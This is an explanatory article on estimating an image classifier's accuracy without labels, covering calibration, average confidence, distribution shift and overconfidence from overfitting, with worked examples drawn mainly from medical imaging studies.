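# Estimating an Image Classifier's Accuracy Without Labels

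## What can be estimated when there are no labels

Label-free accuracy estimation, also called unsupervised model evaluation, is the task of estimating how often a trained image classifier is right on images for which nobody has recorded the correct answers. It is needed when a classifier is used outside the setting where it was developed and tested. The usual way to check accuracy requires labels, which for medical images take specialists' time to produce. Label-free methods instead use the new images, the classifier's outputs on them and, in most cases, some labelled images from the original setting.

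In a typical case, a hospital receives a tumour classifier developed elsewhere. It has thousands of unlabelled tissue images of its own and an accuracy figure that the developers measured on theirs, which may not carry over. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world changes in data, includes a task built from the Camelyon17 collection, using small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to tell whether a patch from a hospital outside the training set contains tumour. A model can be less accurate at a new hospital because hospitals collect and process their data differently.

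A classifier's performance can drop only slightly at a new hospital. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network on patches from one Dutch hospital and ran it on all 34,904 patches from another. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how accurate the network was at the second hospital. If a new stain raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but normal patches would cross the cut-off for "tumour". The receiving hospital cannot tell in advance whether its own loss will be small or large.

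### Basic terms

A classifier gives each image one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by dividing exp(z_j), where z_j is the logit for class j, by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. With logits of 2.0 for "tumour" and 0.6 for "normal", the probabilities are about 0.80 and 0.20. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.80, is the confidence. Accuracy is the fraction of images whose predicted class matches the label. Average confidence is the mean confidence over a set of images. It needs no labels, which is why Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, start from it to estimate accuracy on a hospital's unlabelled scans.

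That estimate relies on the classifier being calibrated, which means that a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, if it makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.80, 800 of them are correct. Calibration depends on the dataset, so a classifier can be calibrated on one hospital's images and badly miscalibrated on another's. A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

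Developers usually split their labelled images into three sets, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, and the validation set to monitor training and catch overfitting, which is when a network fits its training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. The test set is for a final measurement of accuracy, but if developers use it repeatedly, information from it leaks into their choices and the measured accuracy drifts upward. Labelled images from the distribution the model was trained on are called source data, and the unlabelled images on which somebody wants to know its accuracy are called target data.

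Clinics sometimes need a measure other than accuracy. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that labels every scan "normal" is 98% accurate but misses every tumour. Li and colleagues therefore also estimate sensitivity (the share of true cases that the classifier finds), precision and other measures. Most of the literature is about estimating accuracy, but the problems described below affect the other measures too.

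### Three jobs

Researchers use much the same vocabulary for three different jobs, and a method can do one of them well and another badly.

The hospital in the example wants to know the accuracy of one model on one dataset. An estimate is good if its absolute error, the distance between the estimated and the true accuracy, is small. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) score methods by averaging this error over many target datasets.

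A team that has already deployed a model may want to track its accuracy from one batch of images to the next. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe this as estimating a fixed model's accuracy on several datasets. An indicator is any number computed without target labels that is meant to track accuracy. The paper scores indicators by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the indicator accounts for. R² doesn't measure how close the indicator is to the accuracy itself. Suppose the true accuracies on three datasets are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the indicator gives 0.99, 0.94 and 0.89. R² is 1, but reading the indicator as an accuracy gives errors of 9, 14 and 19 percentage points. To convert the indicator into an accuracy, the team would have to fit the line, which requires several labeled datasets.

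For model selection, a hospital with several candidate models and one set of unlabelled images needs to find the best model, or at least a good one, but doesn't need to know how accurate any of them is. Overestimating every model's accuracy by ten points does no harm, but overestimating some more than others can make a worse model look better. For example, if one model has accuracy 0.80 and average confidence 0.95, and another has accuracy 0.85 and average confidence 0.88, choosing by average confidence selects the worse model. A method's success at tracking a single model's accuracy is little evidence that it avoids this error, because tracking one model never involves comparing models with different degrees of overconfidence.

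Researchers usually score such rankings by rank correlation, which measures how well the order given by the indicator agrees with the true order. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six chest X-ray models on unlabelled images from an institution that had contributed nothing to their training. Their best rank correlation with the true order (by AUC rather than accuracy) was 0.943, which with six models means that one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order. A much simpler method, ranking the models by their AUC on held-out source images, recovered the order perfectly with 7,506 such images. With 954 images from a different source, it reached only 0.829, and the label-free score did better.

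A ranking that correlates highly with the true one can still lead to a poor choice if the error is at the top of the list. The relevant quantity for the hospital is regret, the accuracy it loses by installing the chosen model instead of the best one.

### How source and target can differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. The joint distribution of an image x and its label y can change in several ways, three of which have standard names or definitions.

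Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), does not. For example, a hospital that replaces its X-ray machine gets images with different contrast, though its patients are no more or less ill. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classifies scanner changes as covariate shift, which is accurate only if the new machine shows the disease as clearly as the old one. For estimating accuracy from source data, Garg and colleagues add the condition that every kind of target image also occurs among the source images, which a new machine can easily violate.

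Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. In medicine this is usually called prevalence shift. For example, a classifier may be developed at a specialist centre where half the scans show a tumour, then used in a screening programme where one in a hundred does. A suspicious shadow is weaker evidence of a tumour in the screening programme because tumours are rarer there.

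The relation between image and label can also change directly. Castro and colleagues give the example of health centres that use different grading scales, so the same image would get different labels at different centres. Experiments easily mix this kind of change with the others. Koyun (2026) points out in *PRISM*, a benchmark of networks for tissue images, that moving a classifier from a lymph node dataset to a colorectal one changes the tissue, the site and the definition of the positive class at once. Koyun uses the Camelyon17 hospitals to isolate the effect of the images because they share one definition of tumour but differ in scanner, staining and patients.

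### Why every method needs an assumption

Different kinds of shift imply different accuracies, and the unlabelled images are often not enough to tell which kind has occurred.

Suppose scans differ only in whether they show a dark patch. In the source data, half the patients have a tumour. The patch appears in 90% of scans with a tumour and 30% of scans without one. So 75% of source scans with the patch, and 12.5% of those without it, come from patients with a tumour. A classifier that has learned these exact rates outputs "tumour" with confidence 0.75 when the patch is there and "healthy" with confidence 0.875 when it is not. It is calibrated on the source data, and its accuracy there is 80%.

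The classifier now goes to a hospital with 1,000 unlabelled scans, of which 360 show the patch. Here is what the hidden labels would be under covariate shift and under label shift:

| Target scans | Number | Classifier's output | Tumours under covariate shift | Tumours under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With patch | 360 | tumour, 0.75 | 270 | 90 |
| Without patch | 640 | healthy, 0.875 | 80 | 10 |
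| Correct predictions | | | 830 | 720 |

Under covariate shift, 75% of patients whose scans have the patch and 12.5% of the others still have a tumour, so the accuracy is 83%. Under label shift, the patch still appears in 90% of tumour scans and 30% of the others. The 1,000 scans can then include 360 with the patch only if 100 patients have a tumour, which makes the accuracy 72%. The average confidence is 0.83 in both cases because the images and outputs are the same. This matches the accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under label shift, where only a quarter of the confident "tumour" predictions are correct. More unlabelled scans would give a more precise estimate of the 36% share with the patch, but could not be used to tell which shift occurred. If the relation between image and label can change in any way, the labels could agree with the classifier on every scan or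 on none, so any accuracy from 0 to 100% fits the data.

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the source distribution, including labels, and of the distribution of target images, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable exactly when the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y | x) for the target. Suppose two different rules for assigning target labels, A and B, both fit this knowledge and these assumptions. They must disagree about the label probabilities of some images. A classifier that predicts, for each of those images, a label that is less probable under A than under B makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, and the available data cannot show which is true. If only one rule fits, the accuracy of every classifier can be calculated. This condition is demanding, because anyone who knew P(y | x) could construct the best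 possible classifier and would have little need to evaluate a worse one.

Garg and colleagues also compare covariate shift with label shift, using two bell curves instead of the dark patch. They state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. When the source classes are equally frequent and the cut-off is midway between the curves, the two errors are equal. The errors differ at any other cut-off, so it is still true that no single method can be right under both assumptions. That includes the method they propose, average thresholded confidence, which they expect to fail on some shifts.

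Later work finds the same limit in other settings. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a parallel result for classifiers that output a set of plausible labels instead of one, and stress that unlimited unlabelled target data would not help. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) contains an even simpler case, in which the images keep their distribution and a random fraction of the labels changes at deployment. Accuracy falls, but comparing old and new images, or old and new outputs, would show no difference.

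Real images contain more information than a dark patch, which helps to some extent. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, resample the source images to match, and test whether the image features still differ. If they do, label shift alone cannot explain the change. With 250 mammography exams, a test on the classifier's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. If the difference disappears after resampling, label shift is a possible explanation but not a confirmed one. In the dark-patch example, the difference would disappear whichever of the two columns were true. No test on images alone can reveal a new grading scale either.

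An estimator that is wrong about why the data changed can be less accurate than simply assuming that performance stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with customer records instead of images. Recorded activity on a music service can fall because customers use it less or because a database fault fills in zeros. One estimator assumes that behaviour has really changed and reweights old labelled records to resemble the new ones. When behaviour had changed, its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) was off by 0.01 on average. Under the fault it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change in performance. An estimator built on the opposite assumption was off by 0.05 under the fault and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed.

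The assumption therefore has to come from information outside the images. Castro and colleagues advise finding out which patients each dataset includes, which scanners and protocols produced the images, and who labelled them under what policy. A hospital that knows it has the same scanner and diagnostic criteria as the developers, but fewer sick patients, has good reason to assume label shift. A hospital without this information will have to label some of its own scans.

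## Averaging the model's confidence, and when the average equals accuracy

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the target images. It requires one pass of the images through the network and no source data. It relies on the classifier being calibrated on the target images, not only on the source images.

To calculate it for n target images, run the classifier on each one, keep the largest softmax probability as the confidence, s_i for image i, then add up the confidences and divide by n. In symbols, where p_ij is the classifier's probability for class j on image i:

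estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i s_i, with s_i = max_j p_ij

When a target set contains only some of the classifier's classes, *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) takes the maximum probability over those classes only. If the probabilities of K classes sum to one, the largest is at least 1/K, and so is the average of these maximums across images. A two-class tumour classifier that is right on 40% of a new hospital's images therefore still gets an estimate of at least 50%.

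### From ranking predictions to estimating accuracy

The method grew out of work on detecting which individual predictions are wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained networks on the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They then compared the networks' confidence in correct and wrong test predictions. A randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

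This finding is about the order of the confidences, but their average depends on their values. Suppose a classifier has accuracy 0.80 and average confidence 0.80. If every confidence is replaced with the number halfway between it and 1, then 0.60 becomes 0.80 and 0.90 becomes 0.95. The predictions and their ranking stay the same, so accuracy is still 0.80, but the average confidence rises to 0.90.

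Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading softmax probabilities as direct measures of confidence. The wrong predictions in their tests had a mean confidence of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. These figures don't prove miscalibration, because a classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of them is calibrated, yet its mean confidence on its errors is also 0.95. Their test with random noise supports the warning better. The digit classifier's mean confidence was 91% on noise images, which contained no digits, so that average was meaningless as an accuracy. The confidences were still useful for telling digits from noise, since a real digit received higher confidence than a noise image 90% of the time.

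### Why calibration makes the two equal

Let S be the confidence of a prediction on a randomly chosen target image, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy is the probability that C = 1. Calibration on the target distribution means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every confidence s that occurs. Averaging both sides over the target images gives

E[S] = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = P(C = 1) = accuracy

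The first step uses calibration, and the second uses the rule that an event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities within groups, weighted by group size. For example, if 600 images have confidence 0.95 and 400 have confidence 0.70, a calibrated classifier is right on 570 of the first group and 280 of the second, or 850 out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 0.85. Its average confidence is also (600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.85.

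Only the largest probability for each image has to be calibrated, not the whole set of class probabilities. The result also holds separately for each predicted class. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that if the scores are calibrated among the items with a given predicted class, their mean is the fraction of those predictions that are correct. A hospital could therefore estimate the precision of its "tumour" predictions by averaging their confidences.

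### When errors cancel

Calibration is sufficient for the averages to match, but it isn't necessary. The error of the estimate is

E[S] − accuracy = E[S − P(C = 1 | S)]

The quantity inside the brackets on the right is positive where the classifier is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident, so positive and negative values can cancel in the average. Suppose half the images have confidence 0.95 but only 85% of those predictions are correct, and the other half have confidence 0.65 but 75% are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, even though confidence differs from accuracy by ten points in each half.

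A match of this kind depends on the mix of images. If the share of images with confidence 0.95 rises to 80%, average confidence becomes 0.89 and accuracy 0.83. This is a particular risk for networks trained on unbalanced data. Li and colleagues report that such networks tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, so these errors would no longer cancel if class frequencies changed.

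Partial cancellation also explains the 11-point error in the dark-patch example under label shift. Overconfidence in the "tumour" predictions added 18 points, and underconfidence in the "healthy" ones, about 98% of which were correct, subtracted 7. Precision depends only on the "tumour" predictions, so nothing offsets their overconfidence, and the estimate would be 75% when the true figure is 25%.

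### How precise the estimate is

Researchers used average confidence as a baseline for years without working out its statistical properties. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove that if a classifier is calibrated on the target distribution, its average confidence is an unbiased estimator of its accuracy, meaning that the expected value of the average equals the accuracy. They also prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the accuracy as the sample grows. For n independent images, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4n), so with 500 images its standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

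They treat each prediction as a coin toss with its own probability of success, s_i. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which generalises the binomial by letting the probability differ from toss to toss. Its mean is Σ s_i and its variance is Σ s_i(1 − s_i). Dividing the variance by n² gives the variance of the accuracy on these n images. An algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform computes the exact distribution almost instantly, without summing over every possible set of correct predictions.

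Suppose a classifier's confidences on ten scans are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.54. They add up to 8.40, so the estimated accuracy is 0.84. The products s_i(1 − s_i) add up to 1.123. Dividing by 10² gives a variance of 0.0112 and a standard deviation of 0.106. The usual normal approximation, 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.106, would run from 0.63 to 1.05, which is impossible for an accuracy. The exact probabilities are:

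| Correct out of 10 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% |
| 9 | 34.6% |
| 8 | 31.8% |
| 7 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 3.7% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.6% |

Cutting off at most 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval from 6 to 10 correct, or an accuracy from 0.6 to 1.0. This interval has a probability of 99.4%, because the number of correct predictions is a whole number and no interval has a probability of exactly 95%. With 500 scans and the same mix of confidences, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 percentage points, and the normal approximation works well and gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.87.

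This interval is for the accuracy on these particular scans, but a hospital may care more about the model's accuracy on all the scans it will receive from the same source. As an estimate of that broader accuracy, the average confidence has a variance equal to the variance of the confidences divided by n. In the example the confidences have a variance of 0.022, so with 500 scans the standard error is about 0.7 points. Labelling the same 500 scans and counting the correct predictions would give a standard error of 1.6 points, and the hospital would need about 3,000 labelled scans to bring it down to 0.7. The labels are noisier because each one shows only whether a prediction was right, whereas a calibrated confidence is the probability that it was right.

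The intervals account for sampling error but not miscalibration. If the classifier in the example were overconfident by ten points, its true accuracy would be 0.74, outside the interval from 0.81 to 0.87. With 50,000 scans, the interval would narrow to about 0.837 to 0.843 but still be centered on the wrong value. The calculation also assumes the predictions are independent. Patches from the same tissue slide come from one patient and share the same staining, so a classifier may get many of them wrong together, which would make the interval too narrow.

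### Tests of the theory

Kivimäki and colleagues first tested the method on simulated predictions. They drew confidences at random and marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, which guarantees calibration. They simulated a drop in accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8% by mixing in more low-confidence predictions, in steps of 5%, with 1,000 trials at each step. The average confidence followed the accuracy throughout, for batches of 100 and of 500 predictions. In a separate test with 10,000 trials per batch size, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The intervals from NannyML, a monitoring library whose company employs two of the paper's authors, were far too wide. Because calibration was guaranteed, the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real classifiers are calibrated.

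In their second experiment, they let calibration fail. They generated points with two features and a binary label, some easy to classify and some hard. They trained seven kinds of model, none of them neural networks, on a mix with 20% hard points, then adjusted each model's confidences using 25,000 more labelled points. Next, they raised the share of hard points to 40%, 50% and 60% without changing the relation between features and labels, which is a pure covariate shift. At each share, including the original 20%, they estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 points.

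When a straight line separated the two classes, averaging the adjusted confidences estimated accuracy with a mean error of 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the unadjusted ones. An error of 1.3 points is close to the best possible, since chance alone moves the accuracy of such a batch by about one point. Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, was off by 4.9 points even with the adjusted confidences.

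When the labels depended on distance from a circle, the results varied much more between models. Estimates for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, were off by an average of 0.9 points before the shift and 1.0 at the strongest shift. For logistic regression, the average error was 1.4 points before the shift, but at the strongest shift its accuracy had fallen from 80% to 52% while the estimates stayed around 79%. Logistic regression can only separate the classes with a straight line, so it gave similar confidences in easy and hard regions.

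The failure of logistic regression shows that covariate shift alone can destroy calibration. Calibration is measured over all images with the same confidence, and some of these may be harder to classify than others. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.80 on every image, but is right on 95% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right on 80% and therefore calibrated. At a hospital where 90% of the images are blurred, it is right on only 68%, although the probability of each label given the image has not changed. The dark-patch classifier stayed calibrated under covariate shift because its confidence was the exact probability for each kind of scan. Trained models seldom achieve this, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) says that covariate shift often causes miscalibration on the target.

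### Expected calibration error

Developers usually summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it, for a two-class model, as the average distance between the predicted probability of the positive class and the actual frequency of that class among inputs with the same prediction. The version for confidences compares each confidence with the fraction of correct predictions:

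ECE = E[ |P(C = 1 | S) − S| ]

To estimate it, developers sort labelled images into M bins by confidence. For each bin they compute the accuracy A_m and the mean confidence C_m, and then they average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

ECE ≈ Σ_m (n_m / n) |A_m − C_m|

Here n_m is the number of images in bin m. The absolute values stop overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another. So the error of the average confidence on a dataset cannot exceed the ECE on that dataset, but it can be much smaller. In the dark-patch example under label shift, the ECE is 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, while the average confidence is off by 0.11.

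The estimated ECE depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it is the distance between average confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. With many bins, each contains few images, and chance differences between A_m and C_m make even a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues used 20 bins of equal size and measured a calibration error of 0.63% on data they had built to be calibrated. For the squared version of the error, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the number of labelled samples the standard estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins, while the number a corrected estimator needs grows only with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the number of labelled samples needed for the standard estimator and doubles it for the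 corrected one.

A developer can measure the ECE on source data, where labels exist, but the error bound requires the ECE on the target data. In the two-feature experiment, the adjusted models' target calibration error had a correlation of 0.98 with the error of the average confidence for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circular one. Source calibration error predicted that error much less well. In the circular case, logistic regression had the lowest calibration error of all seven models before the shift (0.1%), but its calibration error rose to 27.2% at the strongest shift.

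The same thing happens with real data. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, trained XGBoost models on eight public datasets of tabular records, each with a source part and a shifted target part. They estimated accuracy on 1,000 random batches of 500 records from each part. Results for five of the datasets were as follows, with calibration errors in percent and the last two columns in percentage points:

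| Dataset | Calibration error, source | Calibration error, target | Fall in accuracy | Error of estimate on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| ASSISTments | 0.26 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.43 | 3.87 | 4.4 | 3.63 |
| College Scorecard | 0.48 | 3.52 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| Hypertension | 1.23 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 6.21 |

The paper calls the errors in the last column mean absolute errors, but some are too small for that, because chance alone moves the accuracy of a batch of 500 by about a percentage point. They are consistent with averages in which overestimates on some batches cancel underestimates on others. They therefore measure the estimate's bias, and the error on a single batch would usually be larger.

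The Unemployment and ASSISTments models were both very well calibrated on their source data. The Unemployment model stayed calibrated, but the ASSISTments model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% while its estimated accuracy hardly changed. On College Scorecard, the accuracy estimate was almost exactly right despite a calibration error of 3.52%, so overconfidence and underconfidence must have cancelled out. The precision estimate on the same data was off by 2.84 points.

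Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that an estimator is usable only if its error is smaller than the change in accuracy, since otherwise assuming no change would be at least as accurate. Average confidence met this standard on all eight datasets, though sometimes narrowly. On Hypertension it was off by 6.21 points when accuracy had fallen by 6.6, and on an income dataset by 1.69 points when accuracy had fallen by 1.8.

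Neither of these experiments used images or neural networks. Guillory and colleagues found that the average confidence of image classifiers was generally too high. For ResNet-101, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet photographs, average confidence exceeded accuracy on both held-out photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object.

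## How overfitting raises confidence without raising accuracy

Overfitting is a common reason average confidence exceeds accuracy. Most image classifiers learn by minimising a loss that keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The extra confidence carries over to new images, including those the network gets wrong.

### Why confidence keeps growing during training

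The usual loss is the cross-entropy, also known as the negative log-likelihood. For one image it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training images. A prediction is correct when the correct class has the largest probability, but the loss is zero only when p is exactly 1, which finite logits cannot produce. A network with 100% training accuracy therefore still has a positive loss, and scaling up the logits reduces it.

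Suppose a network gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the confidence:

| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the loss on all of them. On new images, some of which it misclassifies, the same scaling can raise the loss. Suppose the network gives every new image logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, and the first class is correct for 80% of the images and the second for the rest. The average loss is 0.61 with these logits, 0.54 when they are doubled and 0.65 when they are tripled. Tripling them leaves every prediction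 the same, so accuracy stays at 80%, but average confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.95, and the network goes from underconfident to overconfident.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images. After epoch 150, when they cut the training step size tenfold, the average loss on test images rose. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones.

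The entropy of the network's outputs, −Σ p_j log p_j, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It fell throughout training for both correct and wrong predictions, so the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes too.

A network can enlarge its logits by enlarging the weights of its last layer. To test this explanation, Mukhoti and colleagues trained more networks with the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. With γ = 2, the gradient is about 60% of the cross-entropy gradient at p = 0.5, but less than 1% of it at p = 0.95. The last-layer weights were at first larger with the focal loss than with cross-entropy, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, as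 the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated. The cross-entropy of misclassified test images also rose much less with the focal loss.

The growth in confidence harms calibration when a network trains on the same images repeatedly. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks. With only 10,000 training images, its ECE stayed below 0.05 on both training and test images for roughly the first 1,000 training steps, even though its test error was above 20%. Training error then fell below test error, and the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. A network that received new images throughout training kept a low ECE.

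At the end of such a training run, nearly every confidence is close to 1. The average confidence is therefore close to 100% whatever the accuracy, so it overestimates accuracy by nearly the whole error rate.

In these experiments, the ECE on training images was always near zero, and the gap between test and training ECE was no larger than the gap between test and training error. A developer whose network has 99% training accuracy and 91% test accuracy could therefore expect an ECE of at most about eight points on new source images. Carrell and colleagues present this as a pattern in networks trained with cross-entropy and do not claim it as a theorem. Overconfidence can also have causes other than overfitting. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), Bai and colleagues showed that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with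 a large dataset and few parameters.

### The 2017 finding

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the problem widely known. It compared recent convolutional networks with LeNet-5, a five-layer design from the 1990s, on six image datasets and four document datasets. Some of the image results follow, in percent. The last column gives the ECE after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

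| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 84.43 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.79 | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 55.08 | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 73.55 | 10.37 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 72.17 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| Bird species | ResNet-50 | 77.46 | 9.19 | 1.85 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 77.69 | 5.48 | 1.86 |
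| House numbers | ResNet-152 | 98.02 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet-5's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet-110's accuracy was 17 points higher, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, the gap equaled its ECE of 16.5 points, and its average confidence was 88.7%. The house-number network's average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 2 points, because its accuracy was 98% and confidence cannot exceed 100%.

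Guo and colleagues then varied the design of ResNets on CIFAR-100. Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, increased the ECE substantially even where it reduced the classification error. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, reduced the ECE. Calibration kept improving well after the penalty had become too strong for the best accuracy, as we would expect if growing weights cause the overconfidence. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues note that these comparisons don't establish causes.

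In another run, a 110-layer ResNet's test loss rose after epoch 250 while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so its probabilities were overfitting while its predictions were still improving. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) partly explains this. It proves that when a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, training a linear classifier gradually turns its boundary towards the one with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest training points. The boundary turns much more slowly than the training loss falls, so it can still improve after the training error reaches zero, even while the validation loss rises.

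### Newer networks

The 2017 pattern is weaker in many later networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions in the usual way, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. One large vision transformer had 88.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an ECE of 1.7 points, compared with 5.5 points for the less accurate ResNet-152 measured in 2017. The two papers computed the ECE with different numbers of bins, so the comparison is approximate.

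Most of the 180 models were still slightly overconfident on ImageNet, and within model families, higher accuracy still came with worse calibration. A smaller vision transformer was less accurate, at 80.6%, but had a lower ECE, at 1.0 points. Longer pretraining (the initial training on a large general collection) raised one ResNet's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.4%, but also raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

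One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. Minderer and colleagues suggest label smoothing as the cause, since no other family they studied used it. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With three classes and 10% smoothing, the target for the correct class is 0.933 instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at finite logits, and scaling them up beyond that point would increase the loss.

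More recent networks can be underconfident by a wide margin. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and found all of them underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. The study did not separate the possible causes, which include the architecture, the large pretraining collections and the methods used to limit overfitting.

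The results changed when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, continuing their training on specific tasks that used breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. On all four tasks, the convolutional ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the transformers. On ImageNet, the newer networks' ECE had fallen as the images became more corrupted, because growing overconfidence offset the initial underconfidence. After fine-tuning on skin photographs, every network's ECE rose along with its classification error. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from how the networks were trained, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, and not from their architecture.

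Training repeatedly on the same images could explain much of this difference. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models that pass through their pretraining data once are often well calibrated. Fine-tuning usually passes through a smaller dataset many times, which risks overfitting and often worsens calibration. A hospital's classifier is likely to be a pretrained network fine-tuned on a limited number of scans, so it is more likely to be overconfident than underconfident, but only held-out source labels can reliably show which it is.

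### Choosing a checkpoint by confidence or entropy

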